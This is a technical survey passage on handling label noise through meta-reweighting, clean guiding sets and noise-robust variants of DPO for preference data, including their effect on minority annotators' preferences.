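Ghosh and Lan (2021), in *Do We Really Need Gold Samples for Sample Weighting under Label Noise?*, measured how much errors in the clean set hurt performance. They trained Meta-Weight-Net on CIFAR with 1,000 guiding images whose labels had the same kind and rate of noise as the training labels.

As a remedy, they also tested computing the loss on the guiding set with mean absolute error instead of cross-entropy. For an image with recorded label $y$ and predicted probabilities $p$, this loss is $2(1-p_y)$. Summed over all $K$ possible labels, it equals $2(K-1)$ whatever the model predicts, so the gradients for the $K$ labels sum to zero. If a share $\eta$ of the labels is redrawn at random from all the classes, the gradients from the redrawn labels cancel on average, so the expected gradient is $(1-\eta)$ times the clean one. This scaling holds throughout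 training, unlike the one for cross-entropy.

The argument fails when label errors favour a particular class. If cats are labelled "dog" with probability $\eta$, their expected gradient contains $\eta$ times the gradient for "dog", and no other term cancels it.

The main model still trains with cross-entropy, because deep networks are hard to train with absolute error. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

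| Data and noise | Clean guiding set, cross-entropy | Noisy guiding set, cross-entropy | Noisy guiding set, absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% uniform | 90.35 | 88.80 | 90.80 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% two-class | 87.04 | 87.92 | 85.38 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% uniform | 70.39 | 62.95 | 70.76 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% uniform | 63.29 | 55.75 | 63.79 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% two-class | 57.38 | 56.46 | 57.41 |

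With uniform noise, errors in the guiding set lowered performance by up to 7.5 points, and using absolute error as the loss eliminated the whole drop, as the theory predicts. When labels were flipped into two fixed classes, where the theory gives no guarantee, the noisy guiding set did about as well as the clean one with either loss.

Ghosh and Lan's results do not establish that clean labels are unnecessary. They also measured how often a correctly labelled image got a higher weight than a mislabelled one. With the noisy set and cross-entropy, this happened only 25% of the time on CIFAR-10 with 20% two-class flips, so the weights mostly favoured the wrong labels. Yet the model reached 90.67% accuracy, slightly more than with a clean set and far more than the 76.83% reported for plain training. Much of that gain must have come from something other than finding wrong labels. The figure for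 plain training comes from earlier experiments by Shu and colleagues, which used a different learning rate.

Meta-Weight-Net may also tolerate errors in the clean labels unusually well, because its curve averages over thousands of steps. They probably do more harm in Ren and colleagues' method, which computes new weights from each clean batch.

### The right mix of cases

The clean set needs examples that resemble the cases the model will face, as well as correct labels. Du and colleagues ran tests in which the training and test images came from different distributions. Discarding training images that a classifier scored poorly helped if the classifier had learned from clean images like the test images. When they trained the classifier on the training distribution instead, the same filter lowered average accuracy to 62.87%, from 68.26% without filtering. The filter is not meta-reweighting,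 but both methods use a reference set to evaluate training data.

A subtler mismatch arises when the clean set contains only easy examples. Jain, Suggala and Shenoy tested this in *Improving Generalization via Meta-Learning on Hard Samples*, using ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in a thousand classes. They trained an ordinary model and ranked the images by how strongly it favoured the right label over the most likely wrong one. They then set aside the easiest, the hardest or a random selection of images as the clean set and trained a new model on the rest. With the easiest images, accuracy was 83.17%, about a point below the 84.11% from ordinary training. Random images gave 83.87% and the hardest gave 85.09%.

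Developers can accidentally build a clean set of mostly easy examples. Annotators agree most on clear cases, so keeping only the preference pairs on which everyone agrees removes the close calls.

The results are worse for a class that is missing from the clean set. Suppose the clean set for a driving dataset contains vans but no ambulances. A correctly labelled ambulance differs in label from every clean example, so early in training they all lower its weight, which ends up at zero. An ambulance mislabelled "van" shares its label with the clean vans and looks like them, so it gains weight, and the model would learn to classify ambulances as vans.

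Preference data have no fixed classes, but the same problem can arise with types of prompt. If all the trusted pairs are about summaries, the weights of programming pairs depend on whatever the two kinds of text happen to have in common.

### How many clean examples

The random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of examples, so 1,000 clean examples give a gradient ten times as precise as ten do. Accuracy improves much less. In Ren and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 with background flips, 15 clean images were nearly enough for reweighting, and using more than 100 brought no further gain. Fine-tuning on 15 images did much worse, but it caught up at around 1,000 images, or 100 per class.

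Zhang and Pfister (2021), in *Learning Fast Sample Re-weighting Without Reward Data*, repeated the test with 40% uniform flips. They also found little benefit from more clean images, and a very large clean set lowered accuracy somewhat. But accuracy dropped sharply with very few clean images, so 15 images may not be enough for every kind of noise.

In the tests by Du and colleagues, the size of the clean set mattered more. When they cut it to five images per class on three image benchmarks, Meta-Weight-Net averaged 57.01%, below the 57.76% for training without selection. The shortfall came from one benchmark, and Meta-Weight-Net was slightly ahead on the other two. Their own method, which uses larger batches and richer features, averaged 61.48% with five images per class and 65.40% with the full clean set.

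The difference probably comes from what the clean set has to supply. When labels are flipped, the training data already contain nearly everything the model needs to learn, and the clean set only has to help identify which labels are correct. When the test images come from another distribution, the clean set is the only source of information about that distribution, and five images per class represent it poorly.

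### The case for training on the clean set directly

In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) argue that methods for noisy labels waste their clean data. They studied *weak supervision*, in which simple rules label the training data automatically, for instance by marking a film review as positive if it contains the word "beautiful". They used eight English datasets, covering news topics, reviews, question types, relations between entities, and names in text. On the six classification datasets, a majority vote among the rules gave the right label for 55% to 81% of the examples.

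All the models started from RoBERTa-base, a language model with general knowledge of English from pretraining. Zhu and colleagues compared plain training on the weak labels with the reweighting method of Ren and colleagues, the label correction method of Zheng and colleagues, and two methods that train a model partly on its own predictions, BOND and COSINE. BOND and COSINE use clean examples only to choose settings and decide when to stop training, whereas the reweighting and label correction methods also use them to compute weights or corrections.

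In the first comparison, every method had the full clean set that comes with each dataset, which ranged from about 180 to 12,000 examples. A model trained only on those clean examples, with no weak labels, beat all the other methods, including Meta-Weight-Net, in almost every case.

Benchmarks with thousands of clean examples are unrealistic, so Zhu and colleagues then reduced the clean sets. Direct training used one fixed group of settings for all datasets and ran for a fixed 6,000 steps, so it needed no further clean data for tuning. They compared it mainly with COSINE, one of the strongest competitors:

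- With fewer than five clean examples per class, COSINE did better.
- With ten per class, direct training was ahead on three of the four text-classification datasets. It used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters.
- The exception was AGNews, a set of news articles, where COSINE still led LoRA by about a point at 20 examples per class. Another cheap form of fine-tuning, adapters, beat COSINE there.
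- On the two datasets about relations between entities, direct training caught up at 10 to 20 examples per class.
- For finding names in text, direct training won with 50 sentences on one dataset but needed 400 on OntoNotes, which has 18 types of name.

Comparisons with Ren and colleagues' method showed the same overall pattern. Even on OntoNotes, 400 sentences are only about 0.3% of the number of weakly labelled sentences.

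A developer who has both kinds of data can also train on the weak labels first and then on the clean examples, as Zhu and colleagues did. Plain training gained the most from the second stage. With 50 clean examples per class, it matched or beat reweighting and COSINE on every dataset, and even with five per class the sophisticated methods were hardly better. Reweighting gained less, and its results got worse on two datasets, perhaps because it had already used much of the information in the clean examples. It also took 2 hours on AGNews, compared with 0.2 for plain training.

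Training on the weak examples first and the clean ones last usually worked better than mixing the two in one training set or in equal parts in each batch.

With 50 clean examples per class, using the weak labels before training on the clean examples improved results by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets, compared with using the clean examples alone.

Pretraining explains much of this. Early in training, RoBERTa-base predicted the true labels better than the weak ones, even though it was trained only on weak labels. Versions pretrained on far less text, one million or ten million words, fitted the rules' mistakes sooner and had difficulty outperforming the rules. Today's language models have far more pretraining than RoBERTa, so simple training is likely to be even more competitive with them. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2021 result in which a language model reached 85.9% on AGNews with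 four labelled examples in total. COSINE needed 20 to reach 84.2%.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their weak labels come mostly from simple rules, that all their tasks are in English, and that direct training may work less well in languages without a strong pretrained model. They also note that some methods could work without clean data if the developer knew the error rate in advance.

"Ten per class" has no obvious equivalent for preference data, because preference pairs can concern any prompt, while each of the eight tasks has a short, fixed list of labels. OntoNotes has the longest list and needed by far the most clean sentences, which suggests that preference training would need even more clean data. A few hundred trusted pairs may not be enough for direct training to outperform reweighting, but they may be, so any test of reweighting on preference data should include a model trained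 on the noisy pairs and then on the clean ones.

### Where reweighting still does better

Most evidence for reweighting comes from image classifiers without pretraining and with very few clean labels. *Learning to Select Pivotal Samples for Meta Re-weighting* (Wu, Stein and colleagues, 2023) compares methods given the same number of clean labels, between two and five per class. In the paper's "adversarial" noise, all mislabelled images from a given class receive the same wrong label. The table lists this noise as "systematic" and gives test accuracy in percent.

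| Data and noise | Clean labels | No clean data | Fine-tuning | Reweighting, random choice | Reweighting, chosen by clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 60% systematic | 20 | 51.74 | 53.39 | 85.67 | 94.26 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% systematic | 50 | 40.24 | 23.07 | 76.02 | 80.88 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% systematic | 200 | 27.15 | 24.88 | 45.33 | 53.14 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% uniform | 200 | 43.63 | 25.28 | 42.30 | 50.88 |
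| CIFAR-100, human errors | 200 | 49.33 | 51.24 | 57.54 | 59.25 |

With randomly chosen clean images, reweighting beat fine-tuning by 6 to 53 points. The systematic noise is a hard test because most labels in a class are wrong in the same way, and the error can be detected only by using the clean images.

The fine-tuning procedure may also account for part of the gap. Fine-tuning on 50 correct labels should not lower CIFAR-10 accuracy from 40% to 23%, and a gentler procedure might have avoided the drop. In the background-flip experiment of Ren and colleagues, fine-tuning on 100 clean images raised accuracy by 23 points.

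These results are compatible with the critique by Zhu and colleagues, who also found that direct training works poorly with fewer than five examples per class. An image classifier that starts from random parameters cannot learn what a cat looks like from five photographs, whereas a pretrained language model has already learned most of what it needs to recognise a positive review. This difference would explain why fine-tuning caught up at about 100 examples per class on CIFAR-10 but often at 10 on text.

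Results from pretrained image models challenge the critique more strongly. Jain and colleagues guided training on ImageNet photographs with images from ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the same objects. Accuracy rose from 46.1% to 49.1% on other such renditions and from 75.65% to 76.14% on ordinary photographs. Adding the same renditions to the training data instead raised accuracy on other renditions only to 47.4% and lowered accuracy on photographs to 74.89%. But Jain and colleagues mixed the renditions and photographs in one training set, an approach that did poorly for Zhu and colleagues. Training on the renditions last would have been a stronger baseline.

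Du and colleagues also started from pretrained networks, and their learned weights beat the filter trained on clean images by 2.9 points, both with the full clean sets and with five images per class. Their tables include no model trained directly on the clean images, so these results don't answer the objection.

Reweighting and direct training on the clean set can be done in sequence, and Ren and colleagues suggest combining them as the clean set grows. Reweighting should come first, because training on the clean examples quickly brings the clean loss near zero, and Zhang and colleagues found that the weights then stop separating right labels from wrong ones.

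### Choosing which examples to clean

Clean labels cost money, so it helps to choose carefully which examples to label. For the same number of labels, careful selection gained between 1.7 and 8.6 points over random selection, as the last column of the table shows.

Wu and colleagues look for clean examples that would move the weights of all training examples as far as possible, since a weight that hardly changes cannot separate good labels from bad. With $G_j$ for the gradient of training example $j$, collected over several moments in training, and $C_i$ for that of clean example $i$, they want a large value of

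$$\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big|\sum_{i=1}^{M} G_j^\top C_i\Big|.$$

Trying all possible clean sets is out of the question. They therefore move the absolute value inside the second sum, which turns the task into a form of clustering. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model on the noisy data and save its parameters at several points.
2. Compute each training example's gradient at those points, leaving out the part that depends on its label, since that label may be wrong.
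3. Group the gradients into $M$ clusters, giving more influence to long ones.
4. Have a person label the example closest to the centre of each cluster.

Using only the last layer's gradients took 3 minutes, while a version that samples from all layers took 2.5 hours. The slower version, shown in the table, was usually more accurate, but the two tied on CIFAR-100 with human label errors.

The clusters improve coverage by spreading the clean labels over different kinds of image. On a toy dataset with four groups of points, a classifier reached 56.3% accuracy when its six clean points were chosen at random and 92.0% when they were chosen by clustering. (The paper's introduction gives 62.9% and 87.1% for what appears to be the same comparison.) Choosing the images the model was least certain about, a common rule for deciding what to label, did worse than random choice in all five settings in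 the table.

The best clean examples for direct training may differ from the best ones for computing weights. When Zhu and colleagues continued training on clean examples, results were best when about half of the clean labels agreed with the weak ones, and fell sharply when more than 70% did. A clean example corrects the model mainly where the weak label was wrong. A developer should therefore check suspicious labels if the clean set is for direct training, and typical examples if it is for computing weights.

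### Guiding sets without new labels

Some methods pick a *pseudo-clean set* from the noisy training data and use it as if it were clean. Shu, Yuan and colleagues did this by taking the ten images with the lowest loss in each class. For preference pairs, some methods check whether a preference stays the same when the prompt is reworded.

Zhang and Pfister build a pseudo-clean set from the images whose loss falls most after a trial update. The loss on a memorised image is already too low to fall much, and updates computed mostly from correctly labelled examples do little to reduce the high loss on a mislabelled one. The images with the largest drop tend to be correctly labelled and still informative. The method averages these drops over time and refills the set after each pass through the data, with equal numbers from every class. On CIFAR the set held 2,000 images.

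With 40% uniform flips on CIFAR-10, the full method reached 93.7% accuracy without any clean labels, compared with 86.9% for Ren and colleagues' method with 1,000 clean labels. Much of that lead comes from also training on the model's own averaged predictions and from using MixUp, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. Without these two additions, a large enough pseudo-clean set did about as well as real clean images in Ren and colleagues' method.

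At 80% noise, more wrong labels entered the pseudo-clean set and accuracy fell noticeably. Rare classes were also difficult. On a version of CIFAR-100 whose largest class had 200 times as many images as its smallest, the basic method beat plain training by only 0.6 points, and when the largest class was 50 times the smallest, it was 1.3 points worse. Meta-Weight-Net, with ten trusted images per class, beat plain training by about three points in both cases.

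These failures occur because a pseudo-clean set contains no information from outside the training data. It works only if the model learns correct labels more easily than wrong ones, which may not hold when the errors are systematic. If annotators consistently prefer the longer answer, the model learns this rule early and the pseudo-clean set will have the same bias.

Jain and colleagues' best-performing guiding set of hard examples also comes from the training data. They prove that, with unlimited data and sufficiently flexible models, their method identifies the hardest share of the examples and minimises the error on exactly those. This goal is sensible when the labels are right, but when many are wrong, the hardest examples are largely the mislabelled ones, and guiding the weights with them rewards memorising errors.

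At moderate levels of natural noise, the benefit outweighed this danger. On Clothing1M, a set of shopping photographs with labels from sellers, the method reached 73.97%, compared with 72.79% for Meta-Weight-Net and 73.12% for the best competitor. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the hardest examples is not competitive when label noise is very high. A person would then have to check the hard examples' labels first, which would take as much work as for any other clean set.

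## How flipped preferences shift training and which weights undo the shift

Flipped labels pull a DPO-trained model towards indifference between two responses. In an idealised case, we can calculate the size of this shift and which weights would undo it.

### How far flips move the optimum

Take one prompt with two responses, A and B, and suppose that a share $\eta$ of clean judgements favours A. Let $u$ be the implicit reward difference of A over B, so that the model prefers A with probability $\sigma(u)$. The expected DPO loss on this pair is

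$$-\eta\log\sigma(u)-(1-\eta)\log\sigma(-u).$$

Its derivative is $\sigma(u)-\eta$, so the loss is smallest at $u=\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$. If 80% of clean judgements favour A, the ideal difference is $\log 4\approx1.39$.

Flips replace $\eta$ with $q$, the share of recorded labels that favour A. If a judgement for A flips with probability $\varepsilon_A$ and a judgement for B with probability $\varepsilon_B$, then

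$$q=(1-\varepsilon_A)\,\eta+\varepsilon_B\,(1-\eta),$$

and DPO learns $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ instead. With equal flip rates of 20%, $q$ is 0.68 and the learned difference falls to 0.75. With 40%, $q$ is 0.56 and the difference is only 0.24.

Equal flip rates below 50% weaken the preference but never reverse it. Confidence should therefore fall before accuracy does, and *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports this pattern for reward models. Moderate flip rates barely changed accuracy, but flipping 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback cut the calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, from 0.183 to 0.086. The error probably fell because the models had been overconfident. In DPO, a smaller reward difference between the two responses also keeps the model closer to its reference model.

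Unequal flip rates can reverse the preference a model learns. Suppose 60% of clean judgements favour a short answer A over a longer answer B, but tired annotators record 40% of these as votes for B and only 10% of the judgements favouring B as votes for A. Then the share of recorded votes for A is $q=0.6\times0.6+0.1\times0.4=0.40$, and the model learns to prefer B.

### The weights that cancel the shift

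Now give labels for A the weight $g_A$ and labels for B the weight $g_B$. The optimum becomes $\log\frac{q}{1-q}+\log\frac{g_A}{g_B}$. Qu, Li and Yuan prove in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* that the ideal solution of the bilevel problem satisfies

$$\frac{g_A}{g_B}=\frac{\eta/(1-\eta)}{q/(1-q)}.$$

Changing the ratio of the weights can move the inner solution $u$ to any value, and the clean loss is smallest at $u = \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$.

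| Flip rate | Share $q$ of labels for A | Difference DPO learns | Weight ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 1.39 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.75 | 1.88 |
| 40% | 0.56 | 0.24 | 3.14 |

Suppose the original labels favour A over B by four to one. After 20% of them are flipped, 68 of every 100 labels favour A and 32 favour B. Giving each label for A a weight of 1.88 changes the totals to about 128 and 32, which restores the original ratio.

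When both flip rates are equal, the ratio is also the probability that a label for A is genuine divided by the same probability for B. Of the 68 labels for A, 64 (94%) are genuine, and of the 32 labels for B, 16 (50%) are. Dividing 0.94 by 0.50 gives 1.88 again, so weighting each label by the probability that it is genuine cancels the shift. Labels for B keep some weight because a fifth of the clean judgements favour B.

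### Why nobody can simply compute them

The formula requires $\eta$ and the flip rates, which are unknown and differ from pair to pair. Even unlimited noisy labels would not be enough to determine them. A share of 0.68 among the noisy labels could come from $\eta=0.68$ without flips, $\eta=0.80$ with 20% flips or $\eta=0.95$ with 30% flips. These cases need weight ratios of 1, 1.88 and 8.9, respectively. A clean set makes it possible to distinguish them, but the proof makes much stronger assumptions about that set than a real one can satisfy.

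The calculation assumes pointwise optimisation, meaning that $u$ can take its best value for each pair independently, but in a real model all pairs share the same parameters. It also assumes labels in both directions for every pair, whereas most pairs in real datasets have only one label. The weighted loss on such a pair is $-w\log\sigma(u)$, which falls as $u$ rises for any positive $w$. If the label is wrong, a smaller weight slows the model's move towards it and a weight of zero stops the move, but no permitted weight reverses it, so the model can learn the correct preference only from similar pairs.

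The proof also requires that a pair's true label not affect whether the pair enters the training set or the clean set. Clean sets are commonly built by keeping only pairs on which annotators agree, which violates this condition. Suppose 70% of careful annotators would favour A, and a developer keeps the pair only if three of them all agree. All three choose A with probability 0.343 and B with probability 0.027, so A is the label in 93% of the cases where the pair is kept. Weights fitted to this clean set would make the model far too confident.

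Finally, every pair must have some chance of appearing in the clean set. A few hundred trusted pairs cannot cover all prompts and responses, so the weights have to generalise from features of the pairs. Qu and colleagues note that a small clean set can be unrepresentative even when its labels are correct. If a clean set met all these conditions, ordinary DPO on that set alone would reach the same optimum. The theorem therefore shows that suitable weights exist, but not that learning them works better than training directly on the clean pairs.

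Learned weights can also become more even as noise rises, when they should become more uneven. In the example above, the average weight of unflipped labels should be 1.45 times that of flipped ones at 20% flips and 1.90 times at 40%. In a summarisation experiment by Qu and colleagues, who guided the weights without clean labels, this ratio fell from 2.2 to 1.4 as noise rose. More noise makes it harder to learn which labels should get less weight.

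### Corrections that assume a flip rate

Several methods change the DPO loss so that no clean set is needed. Write $\ell$ for the DPO loss on the recorded label and $\ell'$ for the loss on the reversed label. *Conservative DPO* (cDPO), which Mitchell proposed in 2023, applies label smoothing:

$$\ell_{\text{cDPO}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell+\varepsilon\,\ell'.$$

With label smoothing, the model's probability on a pair with a single label stops at $1-\varepsilon$ instead of approaching 1, which limits memorisation. But smoothing increases the shift, because mixing in the reversed label has the same average effect as flipping the data a second time. At 20% flips, the learned probability falls further, from 0.68 to 0.61.

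Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, point out this bias and subtract the reversed loss instead of adding it. Their method, rDPO, uses

$$\ell_{\text{rDPO}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell-\varepsilon\,\ell'}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Averaged over random flips, this loss equals the DPO loss on the clean label. It converts a noisy share $q$ into the clean share $(q-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$. For $q=0.68$ and $\varepsilon=0.20$, the clean share is $(0.68-0.20)/0.60=0.80$.

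The correction works if the flip rate is known, below 50% and the same for every pair. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues tune the rate by cross-validation. The result is sensitive to errors in this rate. When the true rate is 20%, a guess of 10% gives a probability of 0.73 and a guess of 30% gives 0.95. A guess of 35% gives 1.10, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the model's confidence grows without limit.

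Even with the right flip rate, the corrected loss needs more data. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so keeping the same bound takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs. This is the same factor as for random errors in a clean set. The subtracted term also acts as a negative weight on the reversed label, so the loss has no minimum on a pair with one label.

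### Corrections that trust the model's predictions

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, avoid specifying a flip rate. Their method, Dr. DPO, replaces the average loss with

$$-\beta'\log\,\mathbb E\big[\exp(-\ell/\beta')\big].$$

The gradient of this expression weights each pair in proportion to $\exp(-\ell/\beta')$. At the default $\beta'=1$, the weight is proportional to the probability the model assigns to the recorded label, and two pairs with losses of 0.1 and 1.0 get weights of 1.42 and 0.58. Lowering $\beta'$ to 0.1 changes the weights to nearly 2 and 0.

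Dr. DPO, short for "distributionally robustifying" DPO, gives less weight to examples with high losses, whereas the usual form of distributionally robust optimisation gives them more weight to prepare for the worst case. Dr. DPO never estimates how noisy the data are, although *PORT* (2026) describes Dr. DPO's weights as based on estimated noise rates. It assumes that a label to which the model assigns a low probability is probably wrong.

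For $\beta'>1$, the optimum of this loss is $\frac{\beta'}{\beta'-1}\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, so Dr. DPO multiplies the learned difference by a fixed factor. The factor grows as $\beta'$ falls toward 1, which is consistent with Wu and colleagues' finding that the best $\beta'$ falls as noise rises. For $\beta'\le 1$, the learned difference grows without bound, and the model approaches certainty in whichever response has more than half of the labels.

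Liang and colleagues get nearly the same result with ROPO, which adds the term $\sigma(-u)$ to the DPO loss, with $u$ now measured in favour of the recorded label. The added term is half the absolute error that Ghosh and Lan used on noisy guiding sets. Random flips below 50% do not change the term's minimiser, because the minimiser depends only on which response has the majority. Over a whole dataset, Dr. DPO with $\beta'=1$ has the same minimiser as this term. Both tolerate noise by ignoring the difference between a 55% preference and a 95% one. ROPO keeps a small share of the DPO loss, which Liang and colleagues suggest could help a model avoid discriminating against minorities.

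ROPO then alternates between training and filtering. After each round it removes the pairs with the highest loss, usually 20% of all pairs. It also has the model write new responses to the prompts from the removed pairs, and adds pairs that rank an original response above a new one.

The added term helps the filter by pushing the model's preferences further from 50%. Suppose 60% of people prefer the better response and 30% of labels flip. DPO's optimum is then a 54% preference for the better response, so an error of more than four points would put the model on the wrong side of 50%. With $\sigma(-u)$ alone, the optimum is 100%, which leaves a margin of 50 points. In the summarisation data, 60% of the pairs with the highest ROPO losses had flipped labels, compared with about 34% of the pairs with the highest DPO losses.

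In ROPO's ablation, the new loss improved results more than filtering did, although Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part. With 40% of UltraFeedback preferences flipped, the new loss raised Mistral-7B's win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%, adding filtering raised it to 88.1%, and adding new responses lowered it slightly to 87.7%. ROPO assumes that preferences are flipped at random, at a single rate below 50%. It also filters out a preset share of pairs, which the paper acknowledges can remove good pairs or leave bad ones.

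### Estimating who makes the errors

A third approach estimates flip rates during training. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, give each annotator $k$ a reliability $r_k$, the probability that the annotator's label matches an underlying noise-free preference. The method applies expectation-maximisation, which alternates between guessing hidden facts and refitting the model to those guesses. If the model gives a recorded label the probability $p$, one round goes as follows:

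1. Compute the probability that the label is correct: $w=\dfrac{p\,r_k}{p\,r_k+(1-p)(1-r_k)}$.
2. Train the model on a soft label, with weight $w$ on the recorded preference and $1-w$ on the reversed one.
3. Set each annotator's reliability to the average $w$ of that annotator's labels. In practice, a moving average changes it gradually.

When an annotator has reliability 0.9 and the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.05, $w$ is 0.32. The gradient is proportional to $w-p$, which here is $0.32-0.05=0.27$, so the model still moves towards the recorded label, though much less than under DPO, where the corresponding number is 0.95. Cao and colleagues write that a low $w$ reverses the direction of training, but according to the formula this happens only if the annotator's reliability is below one half.

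Xu and colleagues obtain the same gradient, but with a flip rate for each pair instead of each annotator. They predict this rate from response lengths, how predictable the text is, and how strongly the model prefers one response. This allows for errors that depend on content, if those features predict flips. A predicted rate above 50% reverses the label.

RE-PO provably recovers each annotator's true reliability if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly aligned starting model could otherwise lead the method to give wrong labels high weights and correct labels low ones. RE-PO also assumes that each annotator is equally reliable on every pair. When a dataset does not record who labelled what, RE-PO treats all labels as one annotator's and estimates a single flip rate for the whole dataset.

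### Exact corrections and real training

The next table shows the probability of preferring A that minimises each loss in the running example, where 80% of clean judgements favour A. The values assume unlimited labels and, for cDPO, rDPO and RE-PO, the correct flip rate. The ROPO row uses the loss without filtering, at the ROPO paper's main setting.

| Loss | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
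| DPO | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| cDPO | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| rDPO | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta'=1$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ROPO | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| RE-PO | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

By this measure rDPO is exact and Dr. DPO is badly overconfident, but the methods ranked differently in real training. Wu and colleagues flipped labels in HH-RLHF and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model. They measured how often the model ranked test pairs as the annotators had, and how often GPT-4 preferred its answers to the dataset's chosen answers. The table gives both as percentages.

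| Loss | Ranking accuracy, no added flips | Ranking accuracy, 40% flips | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 | 55.2 | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| cDPO | 63.5 | 55.3 | 51.5 | 45.7 |
| rDPO | 64.4 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 53.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 61.7 |

Ranking accuracy depends only on which response the model prefers, and random flips below 50% leave that unchanged at the optimum. DPO's accuracy still fell by more than eight points. The loss must come from limited data and training, including memorised labels, which the pointwise theory leaves out. Giving less weight to improbable labels reduces this damage even when it distorts the optimum. The win rates warrant some caution because Dr. DPO's rose by five points after 40% of the labels were flipped, and the extra errors are unlikely to have improved the model.

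### Errors and honest disagreement

All of these corrections treat some labels as mistakes. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, such as lapses of attention and unclear instructions, from disagreement that reflects people's beliefs and experience. The loss functions cannot separate the two. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A and 30% prefer B because they value different things, and no label is a mistake. DPO learns a probability of 0.70 that A is preferred. With an assumed flip rate of 20%, rDPO raises this to 0.83, and Dr. DPO at its default setting pushes it toward 1, so both reduce the minority's influence.

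Estimating reliability can make this worse. If an annotator always sides with a 20% minority and the model keeps giving the majority's answer a probability of 0.8, full RE-PO updates lower the annotator's estimated reliability from 0.9 to 0.69, then 0.36, then 0.12. Once the estimate falls below 0.5, each of the annotator's labels counts as evidence for the opposite answer. Most real annotators also label many uncontroversial pairs, which would keep their estimates higher.

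Cao and colleagues applied RE-PO to MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified annotators, and found a group with clearly lower reliability whatever starting value they chose. They describe these annotators as noisy, but a low score shows only that someone's labels conflict with the model's predictions. Training with RE-PO raised Llama-3-8B's win rate, adjusted for answer length, from 36.7% to 41.1%. A language model judged the answers, so we cannot tell from the gain whether the low-scoring annotators were careless or had different preferences.

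Studies of disagreement suggest that the second explanation is often right. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted the causes of disagreement in preference datasets into ten categories and found that most disagreements came from factors such as unclear tasks or different tastes in style. In *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024), an expert checked 100 minority labels from each of two text datasets, one about sexism, and judged most to be valid points of view.

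High loss is therefore an ambiguous signal. *Noise Correction on Subjective Datasets* (2023) reports that high-loss examples tend to carry minority opinions, so a filter like ROPO's may remove those opinions along with the errors. Tools that screen annotators have the same problem. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) compared methods for detecting spammers, people who answer without reading. Many of the methods were about equally accurate, but some were far more likely to remove honest annotators who disagreed with others. On subjective questions, spammers were often more consistent than honest annotators, for example because they always answered "No".

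These studies mostly measure what happens to labels. Answering this question would require training a language model with and without noise correction and comparing how well the two versions serve each group, which none of the studies does. *PAFO* (2026) notes that a reward model can favour the majority even without any correction, so the comparison would have to separate that effect from the effect of the weights.

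Knowing which group an annotator belongs to makes the problem easier. In simulations, *NUTMEG* (2025) recovered separate correct labels for a majority group and for a minority group that had a quarter as much data, although accuracy for the minority fell by about four points as spam rose to 25%. *PAFO* trains a reward model on everyone's data, then continues training it on the minority's data.

Which preference pairs count as bad depends on whose preferences the developer wants the model to learn. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), a paper on image generators, treats minority labels as a mix of mistakes and real differences in taste, and corrects for both to match the general public. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) instead trains a reward model for a cultural minority, keeping only the pairs on which a general reward model disagrees with the minority's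 label. A noise filter would remove these pairs first, and they include the minority's own labelling errors.

In meta-reweighting, the people who label the clean set make this choice, because their judgements determine $\eta$. If they all come from the majority, the method will treat minority preferences as errors. Keeping honest disagreement requires clean labels from every group the model should serve. Each pair on which the groups differ also needs several labels, because one label cannot show a 70 to 30 split.

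## Learned weights for preference pairs and reward models

The ideal weights for a preference pair depend on its flip rates and on people's true preferences. Both are unknown, so researchers learn the weights from quantities they can measure, such as how strongly the model agrees with the recorded label. Four recent methods do this for language models and reward models. One needs no trusted labels, another needs a small clean set, and the other two use held-out data with ordinary published labels.

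### Guiding the weights with a reworded prompt

Qu, Li and Yuan's *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* proposes a method called PACMR-DPO, which replaces the clean set with a test of consistency. Its weighting network takes two inputs for each pair. One is the implicit reward difference $u$, measured in favour of the recorded label, and the other is the sum of the two responses' implicit rewards. The network outputs two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the pair's weight is

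$$w=\sigma(a\,u+b).$$

Training starts with $a=1$ and $b=0$, so the first weights equal the model's probability for the recorded label. A pair with $u=1$ gets a weight of 0.73 and a pair with $u=-1$ gets 0.27. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of $u$ but leaves the sum unchanged, so only $u$ can indicate that a label is reversed. The sum can adjust how sharply the weight responds to $u$.

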